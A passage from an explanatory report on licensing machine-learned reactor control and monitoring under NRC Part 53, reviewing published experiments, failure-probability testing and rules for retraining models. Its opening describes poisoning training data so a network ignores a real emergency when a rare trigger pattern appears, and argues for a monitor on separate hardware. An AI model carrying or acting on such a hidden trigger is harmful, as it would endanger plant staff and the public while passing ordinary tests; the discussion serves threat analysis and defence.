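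An attacker who reaches the training data may be able to teach the network to ignore a real emergency whenever a particular pattern appears, such as an odd sequence of readings from three minor sensors, by adding examples that contain the pattern. The pattern almost never occurs by chance, so the network could still pass 300,000 random tests. The 3/*n* bound of 0.00001 would then be correct for random accidents, but it would not apply to an emergency in which the attacker sends the pattern.

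Analysts also have no sound way to estimate how often attacks will happen. A pump does not fail more often because a plant depends on it, but an attacker may choose a component for that reason, and may change plans when the company adds a defence. Multiplying the failure probabilities of several layers makes no sense if one person is trying to defeat them all at once. For these reasons, Zhao treats security as needing its own threat analysis, which reliability evidence can support but not replace. Touzet and colleagues likewise describe threat modeling as a separate branch of risk modeling, for cases where an adversary intends harm.

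An analyst can still use a PRA to calculate the consequences of a successful attack without guessing its frequency. The analyst assumes that an attacker controls the network completely and makes it issue the worst commands the hardware permits, then calculates what the remaining layers would do. The calculation is valid only if the attacker can't also reach those layers, which is a good reason to keep the monitor on separate hardware that accepts no commands or updates from the network's side.

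## What have experiments with learned reactor control and monitoring shown?

Experiments up to December 2026 show that learned software can control a simulated reactor accurately in conditions like those it trained on, and that it can make small power adjustments on a real research reactor. Most show only that the idea is feasible. One study ran enough tests to estimate a failure probability, but only for one task in one simulator. Several learned systems did much worse when conditions changed.

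An applicant could cite any of this work under Section 53.440(a), but none of it would go very far alone.

### Moving control rods with a language model

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model, with 360 million parameters, to change the power of a simulated pressurized water reactor. The model reads the current and target power as text, then writes a position, a starting time and a speed for each of two banks of control rods. A physics simulator called KOMODO carries out these rod movements and calculates the final power.

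The researchers trained versions of the model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulated power changes, then tested each version on 2,000 new ones. The table gives the percentage of tests that ended close enough to the target.

| Final power within | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of target | 6.0 | 26.2 | 92.0 |
| 5% of target | 36.9 | 83.9 | 97.4 |
| 10% of target | 61.5 | 96.0 | 100 |

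One simple conventional rule came within 5 per cent in 40.7 per cent of tests, and another did so in 75.8 per cent. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that better conventional methods exist. The simulator also accepts only one command per run, so neither the model nor the rules could monitor the power and correct it during the run, as an ordinary controller would.

The best version missed the 5 per cent band 53 times, always on requests to change power by less than 10 per cent. Such requests seem easy, since a controller that does nothing still ends up within 5 per cent of the target when the requested change is 4 per cent. In 52 of the misses, the model had tried to move both banks at once, which worked in only 23 of 75 attempts. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model uses this difficult move only when simpler ones are not enough. That explanation fits the failures badly, because a small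 change is least likely to need a second bank.

A designer could block two-bank commands and send those requests to a conventional controller. By the reported counts, this would leave one miss in 1,925 tests, which gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.0025 on the miss rate. But the designer would have chosen the rule after seeing the results, so the rule would need a fresh set of tests. The counts also need checking, because the paper reports a 100 per cent success rate for one-bank moves in one passage and rates of about 97 and 99.5 per cent in another.

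The model was less reliable when the rods started in a different arrangement. Lee and colleagues trained another version on two starting arrangements, with half the data for each. From the usual arrangement, 99.6 per cent of tests ended within 5 per cent of the target. From the mirrored one, only 90.3 per cent did, even though the model had trained on 50,000 examples of it. About 36 of these 2,000 mirrored tests missed by more than 10 per cent, and the worst missed by 21.2 per cent. When the time allowed for the change varied between 60 and 100 seconds, a further version came within 1 per cent of the target in only 22.4 per cent of tests. The training method worked well on a second, simpler simulator, where a retrained model came within 1 per cent in more than 94 per cent of tests.

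This is the only study here that supports a failure probability. The main version made no errors above 10 per cent in 2,000 tests, so by the 3/*n* rule the probability of such an error is below 0.0015 per power change, for changes like the ones in the tests. That bound is still weak, because a plant that changed power ten times a day could have five or six such errors a year without exceeding it. To show that they happen less than once in ten years at such a plant, the company would need about 110,000 tests without one.

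More tests of the same kind would not close two gaps. Lee and colleagues scored only the final power, so a command that sent the power far too high and then brought it back would count as a success. The sensors and rods in the simulator also always worked. Lee and colleagues say that their results do not cover sensor faults or damaged equipment, and that the model would have to be part of a larger system with other safeguards.

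### Following demand with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the Holos-Quad, a design for a gas-cooled microreactor that produces 22 megawatts of heat. Eight rotating drums, each with a neutron absorber on one side, control the reactor's power. Once a second, the learned controller sets how fast they turn. Unlike the language model, it receives the result of each action before choosing the next.

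Tunkle and colleagues trained the controller on a single 200-second schedule, in which power falls from 100 to 55 per cent and then rises to 80. They tuned a conventional PID controller on the same schedule, then compared the two controllers on three other schedules. A PID controller responds to the size, duration and rate of change of an error. The table shows the average error as a percentage of full power.

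| Test schedule | Conventional | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Sharper changes, 200 seconds | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Down to 30% power, 200 seconds | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Slow and sharp changes, 20,000 seconds | 0.0064 | 0.26 |

On the long test, the learned controller's average error was 40 times that of the conventional controller. The amount of xenon in the core, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, changes over several hours, and the learned controller's training runs were too short to include the effect. The controller only partly compensated for it, and a steady error built up.

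Tunkle and colleagues point out that the learned controller stayed within 1 per cent of the target throughout, and that the conventional one had the largest momentary error. An average error of 0.26 per cent is harmless in itself, but the short tests did not reveal it, which is more worrying. A company that had run only those tests, even thousands of them, would have concluded that the learned controller was better.

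The results were worse when a single learned controller set the speed of each drum separately. It had the lowest error on the first test, 0.13 per cent, but used about two and a half times as much drum movement because it moved some drums in opposition to others. The simulator treats the whole core as a single point, so opposing movements cancel out. In a real core they could make one side much hotter than the other. On the long test this controller's average error rose to 2.22 per cent, and when one drum was stuck it soon moved others to the ends of their range.

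Tunkle and colleagues trained another version with a penalty for uneven movement. Its reported errors imply that the long test stopped after about 1,550 of the 20,000 seconds, probably because power passed 110 per cent, where the simulation cuts off. Its average error of 0.68 per cent looks better than 2.22 per cent only because the run ended early. A third design, which used eight copies of one controller, each with its own drum, did much better and kept working when a drum was stuck.

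Tunkle and colleagues also added random noise to the power readings and ran 50 tests at each noise level. The single-speed controller and the eight-copy design both outperformed the conventional controller as the noise increased. They leave biased sensors to later work. Random noise tends to average out, unlike the error from a sensor that always reads too low.

This study supports only a claim of feasibility, because its three schedules amount to about three independent trials and its noisy runs vary the readings more than the situation. Its tests outside the training conditions are the most informative of any study here, and an applicant could learn more from its failures than from many more successful short runs.

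### Estimating what happens inside the fuel

In *Toward Developing Machine-Learning-Aided Tools for the Thermomechanical Monitoring of Nuclear Reactor Components*, Aldeia Machado, Coppo Leite and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to estimate the temperature throughout a fuel rod from four readings on the outside of its metal cladding. A physics model then uses the temperatures to calculate how far the cladding has stretched (its strain), which could help predict when it will fail.

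They first ran 11 simulations of a rod at different power levels, using eight for training, two for validation and one for the test. The network's temperatures matched the simulated ones with an *R*² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. But this was an easy test, because the test rod had a peak heat output of 20 kilowatts per metre and the training set included rods at 18 and 22.

The calculated strain was 10 per cent too high, mostly because of the physics model, not the network. The thermal expansion part of the strain was right to within 0.3 per cent. The physics model left out the way radiation changes the cladding's dimensions, and it underestimated creep, the slow stretching of metal under load. These two errors partly cancelled, so the total error could be quite different in a rod with another history.

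In a second experiment, Aldeia Machado and colleagues simulated 70 rods that had been producing energy for different lengths of time. They trained on 42 and tested on 14, and *R*² ranged from 0.905 to 0.996. By the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, the chance that the prediction error for the next rod of the same kind exceeds all 14 test errors is at most one in 15. A plant might accept this weak bound for deciding which fuel to inspect first, but not for deciding when to shut down.

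The method also has practical problems. In the first experiment, some of the largest temperature errors were in the hottest part of the rod, where accuracy matters most. The simulations varied power and age but apparently didn't include defects such as a damaged fuel pellet, which the tool is partly meant to find. Commercial reactors have no thermometers on the cladding, so a plant would first have to estimate those temperatures from the coolant. The strain calculation took 317 seconds, compared with 7,005 for the full model, but this is still too slow for live monitoring. Aldeia Machado and colleagues cannot yet calculate how errors in the readings affect the network's answer.

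### Tests on a real reactor

Much of the work outside simulators uses PUR-1, a small pool reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. It produces at most 10 kilowatts of heat, and its fully digital instruments record more than 2,000 signals. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) notes that most machine-learning research on reactors relies on simulated data with few of the outliers and missing values found in real records. Operators also add variation, since each may handle the reactor differently in the same circumstances, according to *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025). A monitor that works on PUR-1 has therefore been tested on irregularities that simulators rarely reproduce.

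*Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (2025) used machine learning to identify cyber events on the live reactor. The researchers simulated eight events with physical effects, which gave the system 14 distinct states to recognize. This is a test programme in the sense of 53.440(a), but eight events are very few. If all repeats of an event succeed or fail together, even a perfect score leaves an upper bound of about 0.31 on the chance of misreading the next kind of event. Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, told a programme review that the amount of abnormal data can be a limiting factor.

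The first live control test took place in July 2026. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), a team from the laboratory, Purdue and the University of Illinois first adjusted PUR-1's power remotely with an automatic control loop, then added a reinforcement learning model. The loop linked computers in Idaho, a cloud service in Virginia and the reactor in Indiana. It moved an auxiliary control rod to smooth small fluctuations in power, and nobody at the reactor moved a rod by hand. PUR-1's own safety controls could override it at any time.

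This demonstration is the best evidence so far that a learned controller can work with real rods, sensors and networks. But Idaho National Laboratory did not report how long the test lasted, how many adjustments the controller made, how large the remaining errors were, or whether anything went wrong. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) adds no figures, so the demonstration is evidence only that learned control is feasible.

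PUR-1 is also an incomplete prototype of a power plant, since the Holos-Quad would produce about 2,000 times as much heat. At PUR-1's power, heat and xenon probably have too little effect on the chain reaction to expose the weakness that Tunkle and colleagues found in their long test. PUR-1 is a good place to test the software, the rod motor and the communications, but an applicant would need other evidence for the behaviour of a hotter core.

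The communications should be tested separately. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the computer model that follows the reactor using live data and can work with conventional, predictive or reinforcement-learning controllers. The whole loop, from reading the sensors to returning a command, has to take less than a second. Encrypting and sending up to 2,000 signals took about 0.39 seconds on average. For a risk assessment, the average matters less than how often a message arrives too late and what the rod does in the meantime.

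Tests of that kind were on the agenda before the July demonstration. Agarwal (2026), in *An Overview on Autonomous COntrol for Reactor TechNologies (ACORN)*, lists eight scenarios that a separate Idaho project proposed for PUR-1:

- steady power at several levels
- moving between power levels
- a drifting or noisy sensor
- drift or noise in the position of the auxiliary rod
- false data in a sensor signal
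- blocked or delayed communications
- false data and blocked communications together
- an unexpected change in the chain reaction

The July test, as the laboratory described it, resembles the first of these. The last six would strengthen a risk case much more, even with only a few trials of each, because they show how the controller behaves when something is wrong. As of March 2026, the project had moved the rod remotely and set up two-way communication, but the hardware demonstration was still in progress.

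Agarwal also reports a survey that drew 47 responses from reactor developers, equipment suppliers and universities. Only 21 per cent of respondents considered AI necessary for autonomous operation. A company that wants a learned controller may therefore have to explain to its own engineers, as well as to the NRC, why a conventional one is inadequate.

### Giving the learned part a smaller job

Some groups give the learned part a smaller role. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control* keeps a plant's existing controller and adds a learned signal to help with difficult changes in power. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025), a learned controller proposes power levels for a simulated salt-cooled reactor, and a separate program checks them against the plant's limits before passing them on. An applicant could base a bounded claim on that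 check, as with other forms of runtime assurance.

The checks in the design that Chatzidakis presented for PUR-1 are only partly independent of the learned part. Fixed rules first restrict the available actions. A neural network then forecasts what each remaining action would do, and the system discards any that the network predicts would break a safety limit. The fixed rules support a bounded claim, but the last step depends on the accuracy of the forecast. If the network wrongly predicts that a dangerous action is safe, the system may choose it.

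### How many tests would a risk case need?

None of these studies ran close to the 30,000 failure-free tests needed to support a failure probability of one in 10,000. Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 tests for each version of their model, and the other studies with published counts tested far fewer distinct situations.

A company could simulate 30,000 accidents quickly on a fast simulator, but fast simulators leave out a lot of physics. A detailed simulation that combines several kinds of physics typically takes 8.6 hours on a high-performance computing cluster, according to Theos and colleagues. If each accident took that long, all 30,000 would need 29 years of cluster time. A company would probably have to run most of its tests on the fast simulator and check a sample on the detailed one, including the cases where their results are most likely to differ.

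It would also need a much wider range of tests. Lee and colleagues always started from the same power with working equipment, and Aldeia Machado and colleagues varied only the power and age of a rod. A test plan for a power controller would need to cover low power, high xenon, stuck rods, biased sensors and late messages, separately and in some combinations. It could start with small power changes, long periods and unusual rod positions, since these are the conditions in which published failures occurred.

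For routine power control, a plant could collect operating experience fairly quickly. A plant that changes power ten times a day would make 3,650 changes in a year. If none of them went wrong, the upper bound on the failure probability would be about 0.0008 per change, provided the year was typical and the changes were reasonably independent. The company could first run the learned controller alongside the conventional one, recording the learned controller's commands without carrying them out. This is a safe way to find obviously bad commands, but it cannot show how the reactor would have responded to the learned controller, so the company would still need a period of live operation within tight limits.

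## Can a model be retrained after the plant is licensed?

Yes, and the licensee can often do it without NRC approval. Part 53 allows this for changes that leave the technical specifications as they are and pass tests on risk, accident doses and defence in depth. A retrained network in a minor role should usually pass. Continuous learning is much harder to fit in, because the rules are written for changes that somebody evaluates before the plant uses them.

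### What counts as a change

Section 53.1540 defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design feature or its design criteria, the way the plant performs or controls that feature's functions, or an evaluation showing that the functions will be accomplished. Retraining a network that starts a cooling pump gives it new weights, which alter how the plant controls a function and make the old test results obsolete. Retraining is therefore almost certainly a change, even if the network's inputs, outputs and computer stay the same.

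The approval test applies to the plant and procedures as described in the final safety analysis report, which sets out the design and the company's case for its safety. A company probably couldn't avoid the test by describing its network too vaguely for a later version to contradict, because the described facility also includes performance requirements and the evaluations behind them, according to the eCFR. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Technology Inclusive Risk Informed Change Evaluation (TIRICE)* (2024) gives similar guidance to the industry. An engineer who replaces a relay that the report never mentions still has to consider the effect on the diesel generator it serves.

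A network can also perform worse without being modified. As pumps wear and heat exchangers clog, accidents may differ from the ones it was trained on. The company has modified nothing, so only the monitoring rules apply. But if the company starts adjusting the plant's output to follow grid demand, it has changed its procedures and must consider how this affects the network's performance, even if the software stays the same.

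### When the company may proceed alone

Under Section 53.1550, the company needs a licence amendment if a change requires new technical specifications or does any of the following:

- makes an event sequence risk-significant when it was not before
- pushes an event sequence past its evaluation criteria
- pushes a risk metric past its objective, or alters the metric or objective
- departs from the described method of analyzing design-basis accidents, with some exceptions
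- moves equipment out of the safety-related class
- reduces defence in depth more than minimally
- creates a new design-basis accident
- increases the consequences of a design-basis accident more than minimally

The company makes this judgement itself. It must write down its reasons, keep records of plant changes until the licence ends, and send the NRC a brief summary at least every 24 months. The NRC might therefore not read about a retrained network until two years after the plant began using it.

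An amendment takes longer. The NRC normally gives the public 30 days to comment before granting one. It can hold any hearing after granting the amendment if the change would not significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident already analyzed, create the possibility of a new kind of accident, or significantly reduce a safety margin. A company might go through this process for one major retraining, but is unlikely to do so every month.

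A plant that uses a certified standard design also needs an exemption to change the certified information. A vendor that hopes to improve its network over time should keep the weights out of that information.

### The older test and the new guide

For plants licensed under Parts 50 and 52, 10 CFR 50.59 determines when a change needs NRC approval. A licensee needs approval if, among other things, the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions, or could cause a malfunction whose result differs from any already evaluated. NEI 96-07, the industry's main guidance on the section, treats an increase as more than minimal if it more than doubles a component's calculated failure likelihood.

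Engineers can rarely calculate a digital system's failure probability with confidence, so the NRC also allows a qualitative argument. Under a 2018 supplement to the NRC's Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-22, a licensee can use the system's design features, the quality of its development process and its operating experience to argue that failure is sufficiently unlikely. The NRC did not intend the supplement for wholesale replacement of reactor protection systems. A later appendix to NEI 96-07 covers digital changes in more detail. For a learned component, design features are the most promising support, especially hardware limits on what the component can command. Operating experience is weaker support because each retraining produces a version that has none.

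Regulatory Guide 1.261, which the NRC issued in June 2026, offers some newer plants an alternative. According to the Federal Register, it endorses, with clarifications, the Nuclear Energy Institute's method for plants that used NEI 18-04, the industry's risk-based licensing method, and its companion guidance on safety analysis reports. The older criteria may not suit those plants well because their licences rely more heavily on a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The licensee must still request an exemption from 50.59 and a matching licence condition.

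Engineers apply the method after concluding that a change is safe. They first check whether another regulation governs the change or it alters the technical specifications. They then screen it for any adverse effect on a safety function, however small. If a diesel generator must start within 12 seconds, slowing its start from 10 seconds to 12 needs no further evaluation, but slowing it to 13 does. Engineers evaluate any change with an adverse effect against nine criteria, and the licensee needs approval if any one of them applies.

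| Effect of the change | Part 53 | 50.59 | Guide 1.261 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A component fails more often | Approval if this breaches a risk or defence-in-depth criterion | Approval if the increase is more than minimal | Approval if the component becomes risk-significant or breaches another criterion |
| A new kind of failure appears | Approval if it creates a new design-basis accident or a newly risk-significant sequence | Approval if it could cause a new type of accident or a malfunction with a different result | Much as in Part 53 |
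| A design-basis accident gives a higher dose | Approval if more than minimal | Approval if more than minimal | Approval if the rise exceeds 10% of the gap to the limit |
| Defence in depth gets weaker | Approval if more than minimal | No separate criterion | Approval if the overall judgement of its adequacy changes |

The 10 per cent threshold could matter for frequent retraining because it applies to each change separately. If an accident has a calculated dose of 2 rem and the limit is 25, the gap is 23 rem, so one change may raise the dose by 2.3 rem without approval. The next change may raise it by 10 per cent of the remaining gap. A company that retrained a safety-related controller every quarter and used the full allowance each time could raise the dose from 2 rem to about 15 in two years without needing approval under this criterion. Part 53 does not define "minimal", but Section 53.1545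 requires the company to report the cumulative effect of its changes on safety margins at least every 24 months.

The method offers little guidance on learned software. The software in its screening examples calculates what happens in an accident and does not control equipment. The NRC has also not clearly extended the guide to Part 53. The draft *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2025) applied only to plants under Parts 50 and 52. NRC staff expected the method to be compatible with Part 53 without exemptions and said they might update the guide to cover it. The notice of the final version still describes the method only as an alternative to 50.59. A Part 53 licensee can borrow the reasoning but should not assume that the NRC has accepted the method for Part 53.

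### A fixed model retrained on plant data

In the invented plant from earlier sections, a fixed network controls the backup cooling loop. After two years, the company retrains it on the plant's own records and tests both versions on the same 1,000 simulated accidents.

| Failures | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 900 accidents at full power | 85 | 40 |
| 100 accidents at low power | 5 | 20 |
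| All 1,000 | 90 | 60 |

Retraining produces a different network, so the company has to screen it. Reloading the old network from a backup after its file became corrupted would have been maintenance, which the industry method leaves to other rules. The retrained network is better overall but four times as likely to fail at low power. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance, a change with both good and bad effects needs a full evaluation that focuses on the bad ones. Most retraining will probably need one, since a new version is rarely better than the old one under all conditions.

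Suppose a tenth of the main loop's failures happen at low power, and the network causes all failures of the backup loop. The plant then loses all cooling at low power with a frequency of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.002 × 0.2 = 4 × 10⁻⁶ per year,

up from 1 × 10⁻⁶. If the company's criteria allow such an accident up to 5 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, the increase is acceptable. However, the company needs approval if the increase makes this sequence risk-significant for the first time. If the sequence was risk-significant already, that criterion does not apply.

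Defence in depth may be the harder criterion to meet. In one of the Nuclear Energy Institute's examples, an auxiliary cooling system has a reliability target of 98 per cent overall and 90 per cent when the plant has lost its normal power. A new power source would reduce reliability in the second case to 75 per cent. Reviewers could not be sure that defence in depth would remain adequate, so the change needed approval. If the invented company had set a target of 90 per cent for its backup loop at low power, the new network's 80 per cent would probably mean that its change needed approval too.

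Under Part 53, the decision therefore depends on whether any important accident sequence or layer of defence has become too much worse, regardless of the average. Under 50.59, having fewer total failures helps, but the decision probably depends on whether the new version can fail with a different result. The old version might have failed only by leaving the pump off, while the new one sometimes sends cold coolant into a reactor that is operating normally. A hardware limit on the flow would help the company under either rule.

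Part 53 can be more lenient when a component gets worse overall. If retraining raised the loop's failure probability from 0.1 to 0.22, the plant would lose all cooling 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, still within the company's criteria. Under the guidance for 50.59, the change would need approval because it more than doubles the failure probability. But the loop's reliability would fall from 90 to 78 per cent, so the defence-in-depth criterion could easily make approval necessary under Part 53 too.

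Whether retraining a safety-related network requires a license amendment depends largely on how the company words its technical specifications. If they name a software version, every retraining needs an amendment. If they only require the network to start the pump within 60 seconds, they don't have to change as long as the retrained version meets that limit. The company would still have to repeat its tests. A thousand test accidents are plenty to support a failure probability near one in ten, but a claim of one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 tests without a failure for each new version.

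### A changed alarm threshold

Suppose a machine-learning model warns operators that the main loop is losing flow, so they can start the backup pump by hand. It gives too many false alarms, and the staff want to raise the confidence threshold for an alarm. Raising the threshold would leave the model's weights unchanged, but real alarms would come later.

Under both systems, the company's freedom to change the alarm threshold depends on whether the safety case relies on the alarm coming by a certain time. If the alarm only helps staff plan maintenance, the company can change the threshold freely. If the safety analysis assumes that operators have 20 minutes to act, a new threshold that cuts their time from 30 minutes to 22 keeps the assumption true, but one that cuts it to 15 does not. In a similar example from the Nuclear Energy Institute, longer shifts mean that staff inspect the plant every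 six hours instead of every four. That change needs a full evaluation because the safety report assumes that a broken pipe goes unnoticed for at most four hours.

The company should check the shortest warning as well as the average. A fixed temperature alarm sounds at the same temperature every time, but a learned model may reach a given level of confidence early in one accident and late in another. A threshold that gives 22 minutes of warning on average could give 12 in a slow leak. Even where the 20-minute assumption holds, the analyst has to recalculate the risk if the PRA gives operators a lower error rate with 30 minutes than with 22.

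If the threshold appears in the technical specifications, the company needs an amendment to change it under either system, even if the change is an obvious improvement. Otherwise, a threshold change is the easiest of the three cases to evaluate, because engineers can run recorded and simulated data through the unchanged model and count how many alarms come too late.

### A model that updates continuously

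A model that adjusts its weights every hour would make 8,760 updates a year. If each update is a change to the described plant, the company has to evaluate it before it takes effect and keep a written record of the reasons, which no engineering department could do by hand at that rate.

The company could argue that the change happened once, when it installed the learning system, and that later updates are part of normal operation. Plant staff already correct neutron detector readings regularly to match the reactor's measured heat output, without treating each correction as a redesign. The argument is reasonable if the safety report describes the learning process and analyzes everything it could lead to. Under both Part 53 and 50.59, the decision then depends on whether the safety case holds for every state the model could reach.

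For most networks, nobody can list those states. But a mechanical limit on rod speed or a simple independent monitor can bound the worst command whatever the weights are. If the plant can withstand that command at any moment, the company has a good case. If the plant depends on the model acting correctly, the company would have to show that no sequence of updates could make the model unreliable, which seems infeasible.

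Section 53.710(b) also requires the company to identify who may make configuration changes to safety-related and NSRSS equipment, and to ensure that every affected part of the organization is formally notified and approves. A model that updates its own weights overnight does not fit this procedure, unless the NRC accepts that such updates are not configuration changes. The requirement does not cover non-safety-significant equipment, so a model that only reduces pump wear could keep learning, provided it cannot interfere with equipment that is covered.

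The company can get most of the benefit by keeping the installed network fixed while a copy learns from live data without controlling anything. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's method, gathering information without affecting the plant needs no full evaluation. Every few months, staff freeze the copy, test it and decide whether to install it. The company then has a fixed model to evaluate, as in the retraining example. The installed network adapts more slowly this way, but a reactor's equipment usually ages over months or years, so the loss is probably small.

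### Noticing drift in time

Section 53.715 requires a programme to monitor the performance or condition of safety-related and NSRSS equipment. The company must take corrective action when equipment misses its goals, and must evaluate the monitoring at least every 24 months, considering industry-wide experience where practical. For safety-related equipment, Section 53.710 adds surveillance tests to the technical specifications.

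Waiting for real failures would take too long. The invented plant needs its backup loop about once in ten years, or an average of 0.2 times in a 24-month period. Testing the loop every month would give 24 results in that period. Suppose the loop is expected to fail one test in ten, and the company investigates if it sees six or more failures. If the loop is healthy, the chance of a needless investigation is 3 per cent. If the failure probability has tripled to 0.3, the company has a 77 per cent chance of noticing.

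This works only because the loop is fairly unreliable. For a protection system that should fail at most once in 10,000 demands, 24 successful tests provide almost no evidence that it meets that limit. The tests also have to resemble accidents, and staff will not overheat a real reactor to test its network.

Ordinary operation can give an earlier warning. Suppose the company also predicts the temperature of the coolant leaving a heat exchanger, using the simulator on which the network was trained. The daily prediction errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. If deposits in the heat exchanger shift the temperature by 0.5 °C, one day's reading will not reveal it. But the average of 30 independent daily errors has a standard error of 1/√30, or 0.18 °C, so the shift is detectable within about a month.

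Such a shift shows that the plant no longer matches the training data, but not that the network would fail in an accident. To check whether it would, engineers can adjust the simulator to match the plant's current condition and repeat the accident tests. Replaying the original test cases shows only that the network has not changed. Unlike a pump, which staff test with all its wear, a fixed network does not wear, so its tests have to include the wear in the rest of the plant.

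Some faults would escape all these checks. Normal operation may never reveal drift in a sensor that matters only in severe accidents, so staff have to calibrate that sensor separately. A continually learning model must also be compared with a frozen earlier version, because the learning model can adapt to a slowly failing sensor and make the prediction errors disappear.

The results should also go into the risk analysis. Section 53.450(c) requires the company to maintain that analysis at least every five years, and a network retrained quarterly would go through 20 versions in that time. Section 53.1550 requires each change to meet the risk criteria when the company makes it, so the company needs a current estimate of each new version's failure probability and can't rely on the first version's until the five years are up.

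### Approving updates in advance

A company that expects to retrain its model often could ask the NRC to approve a range of updates in the original licence. US law has let the Food and Drug Administration approve such plans for medical devices since 2022. Part 53 has no equivalent provision, but it doesn't appear to forbid such plans.

The plan might fix the network's inputs, architecture and hardware limits, restrict where training data may come from, and set the tests that each version must pass. It would also need to limit how often the company can test a new version, because each attempt gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. If the company tests a bad version every month and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes in a year is 46 per cent. For a limit of one failure in 10,000, keeping the chance for the whole year at 5 per cent would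 require about 55,000 tests without a failure for each version, instead of 30,000. The company should also use new accident scenarios each time, so that the network does not gradually learn the test.

The company could describe the plan in the safety analysis report and analyze its worst permitted result there, which would shorten each later evaluation. It could also make the procedure binding by putting it in the administrative part of the technical specifications. A third option is an NRC-approved programme document, since Section 53.1565 lets a company make changes described in such a document if they conform to it. But the document would not clearly replace the test in Section 53.1550, which stops applying only when regulations set more specific criteria, so the company should expect to write at least a brief evaluation for each update.

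Fuel reloads offer a useful precedent. Since 1988, the NRC has let plants move certain operating limits that change with each fuel load out of the technical specifications and into a separate report. The plant recalculates those limits with approved methods and doesn't need a license amendment each time. Network updates could work similarly, with an approved training and testing method and a report on each version. The comparison is weakest on the method, because engineers calculate fuel limits from well-understood physics, while no one has an accepted way to show that a training method will always produce a safe network.

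As of July 2026, neither the change rules in Part 53 nor the NRC's June 2026 notice of Regulatory Guide 1.261 contained anything specific to retraining. It is therefore unclear from them whether retraining counts as a change, or whether the NRC would accept a plan to retrain a learned component. According to the NRC draft, staff expected in 2025 to prepare more guidance on maintaining risk assessments, monitoring performance and evaluating changes to equipment in the middle safety class. Part 53 may also change, because the 2026 proposal to rewrite Parts 50 and 52 includes conforming changes to it, according to the NRC. A company that wants regular retraining would be wise to raise it in the licence application, when reviewers are already examining how the network works and what protects the plant if it fails.

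## Would a developer using AI choose Part 53?

A developer whose reactor already suits Part 53 would gain some freedom to use a learned component, but AI alone is rarely reason enough to choose Part 53. Companies already get several of the same benefits under Part 50, and the NRC has proposed changes that would narrow the gap further. A very small reactor might do better under a separate framework, Part 57, if the NRC adopts it.

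### Who has applied

Companies could file Part 53 applications from 29 April 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. The NRC had received none by 17 November, according to Gayed's investor newsletter, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (2026). A search on 6 December 2026 also found none, so no Part 53 application relies on learned control or monitoring. The NRC had estimated that two companies a year would apply between 2025 and 2027. But companies usually spend years preparing an application, and the framework had been open for only seven months.

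One company has publicly committed to Part 53. World Nuclear News' *Newcleo sets out plan for US licensing of reactor* (July 2026) reported that the French-based developer had sent the NRC a plan for a 200-megawatt reactor cooled by molten lead. According to newcleo's *U.S. LFR-AS-200 Reactor Technology Regulatory Engagement Plan*, the company chose Part 53 because it suits reactors not cooled by water and removes the need for exemptions. Newcleo will submit preliminary papers until the end of 2027 and hopes to start the first plant in the early 2030s. The plan's description of the reactor and licensing approach does not mention learned control, but newcleo could still add it, because the company intends to seek a construction permit first and an operating licence later.

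Other developers have used the risk-based method behind Part 53 without using Part 53. TerraPower's Kemmerer plant received a construction permit under Part 50, and POWER Magazine describes its application as the first power reactor application to rely fully on the Licensing Modernization Project's method. The NRC used the same method to review Long Mott, a Texas plant with four X-energy reactors, and issued its construction permit in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026). The 18-month review began before Part 53 existed. The permit announcement does not mention the kind of control model that X-energy described to the NRC in 2021.

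A developer can put a learned controller in the middle equipment class under Part 50 today but may need exemptions from other requirements.

### The same controller under four sets of rules

The routes differ most in the kind of argument they accept. The table compares them for a network that controls a backup cooling loop.

| | Parts 50 and 52 today | Proposed rewrite of Parts 50 and 52 | Part 53 | Proposed Part 57 |
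|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | PRA for a combined licence | More uses for PRA results | PRA, other systematic risk evaluations, or both | No PRA; an analysis of a worst or maximum credible accident |
| Departing from a prescriptive rule | Exemption or approved alternative | Risk-informed alternative without an exemption | Fewer such rules to depart from | Prescriptive criteria in six areas |
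| Quality assurance | Appendix B if safety-related | Appendix B or a graded alternative | All, some or none of Appendix B, depending on class | Modelled on a standard for research reactors |

#### The rewrite of the older rules

The NRC's July 2026 proposal contains 17 provisions. At a meeting that month, NRC staff took the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards through several that would affect learned components, according to the NRC transcript, *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026).

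A new Section 50.220 would let applicants propose risk-informed alternatives to prescriptive acceptance criteria without requesting exemptions. A company could argue that a network needs no spare because its failure would hardly change the plant's risk. It is less clear whether this would help with IEEE 603, the binding standard that contains the single-failure criterion, because the older rules already have a separate procedure for alternatives to that standard.

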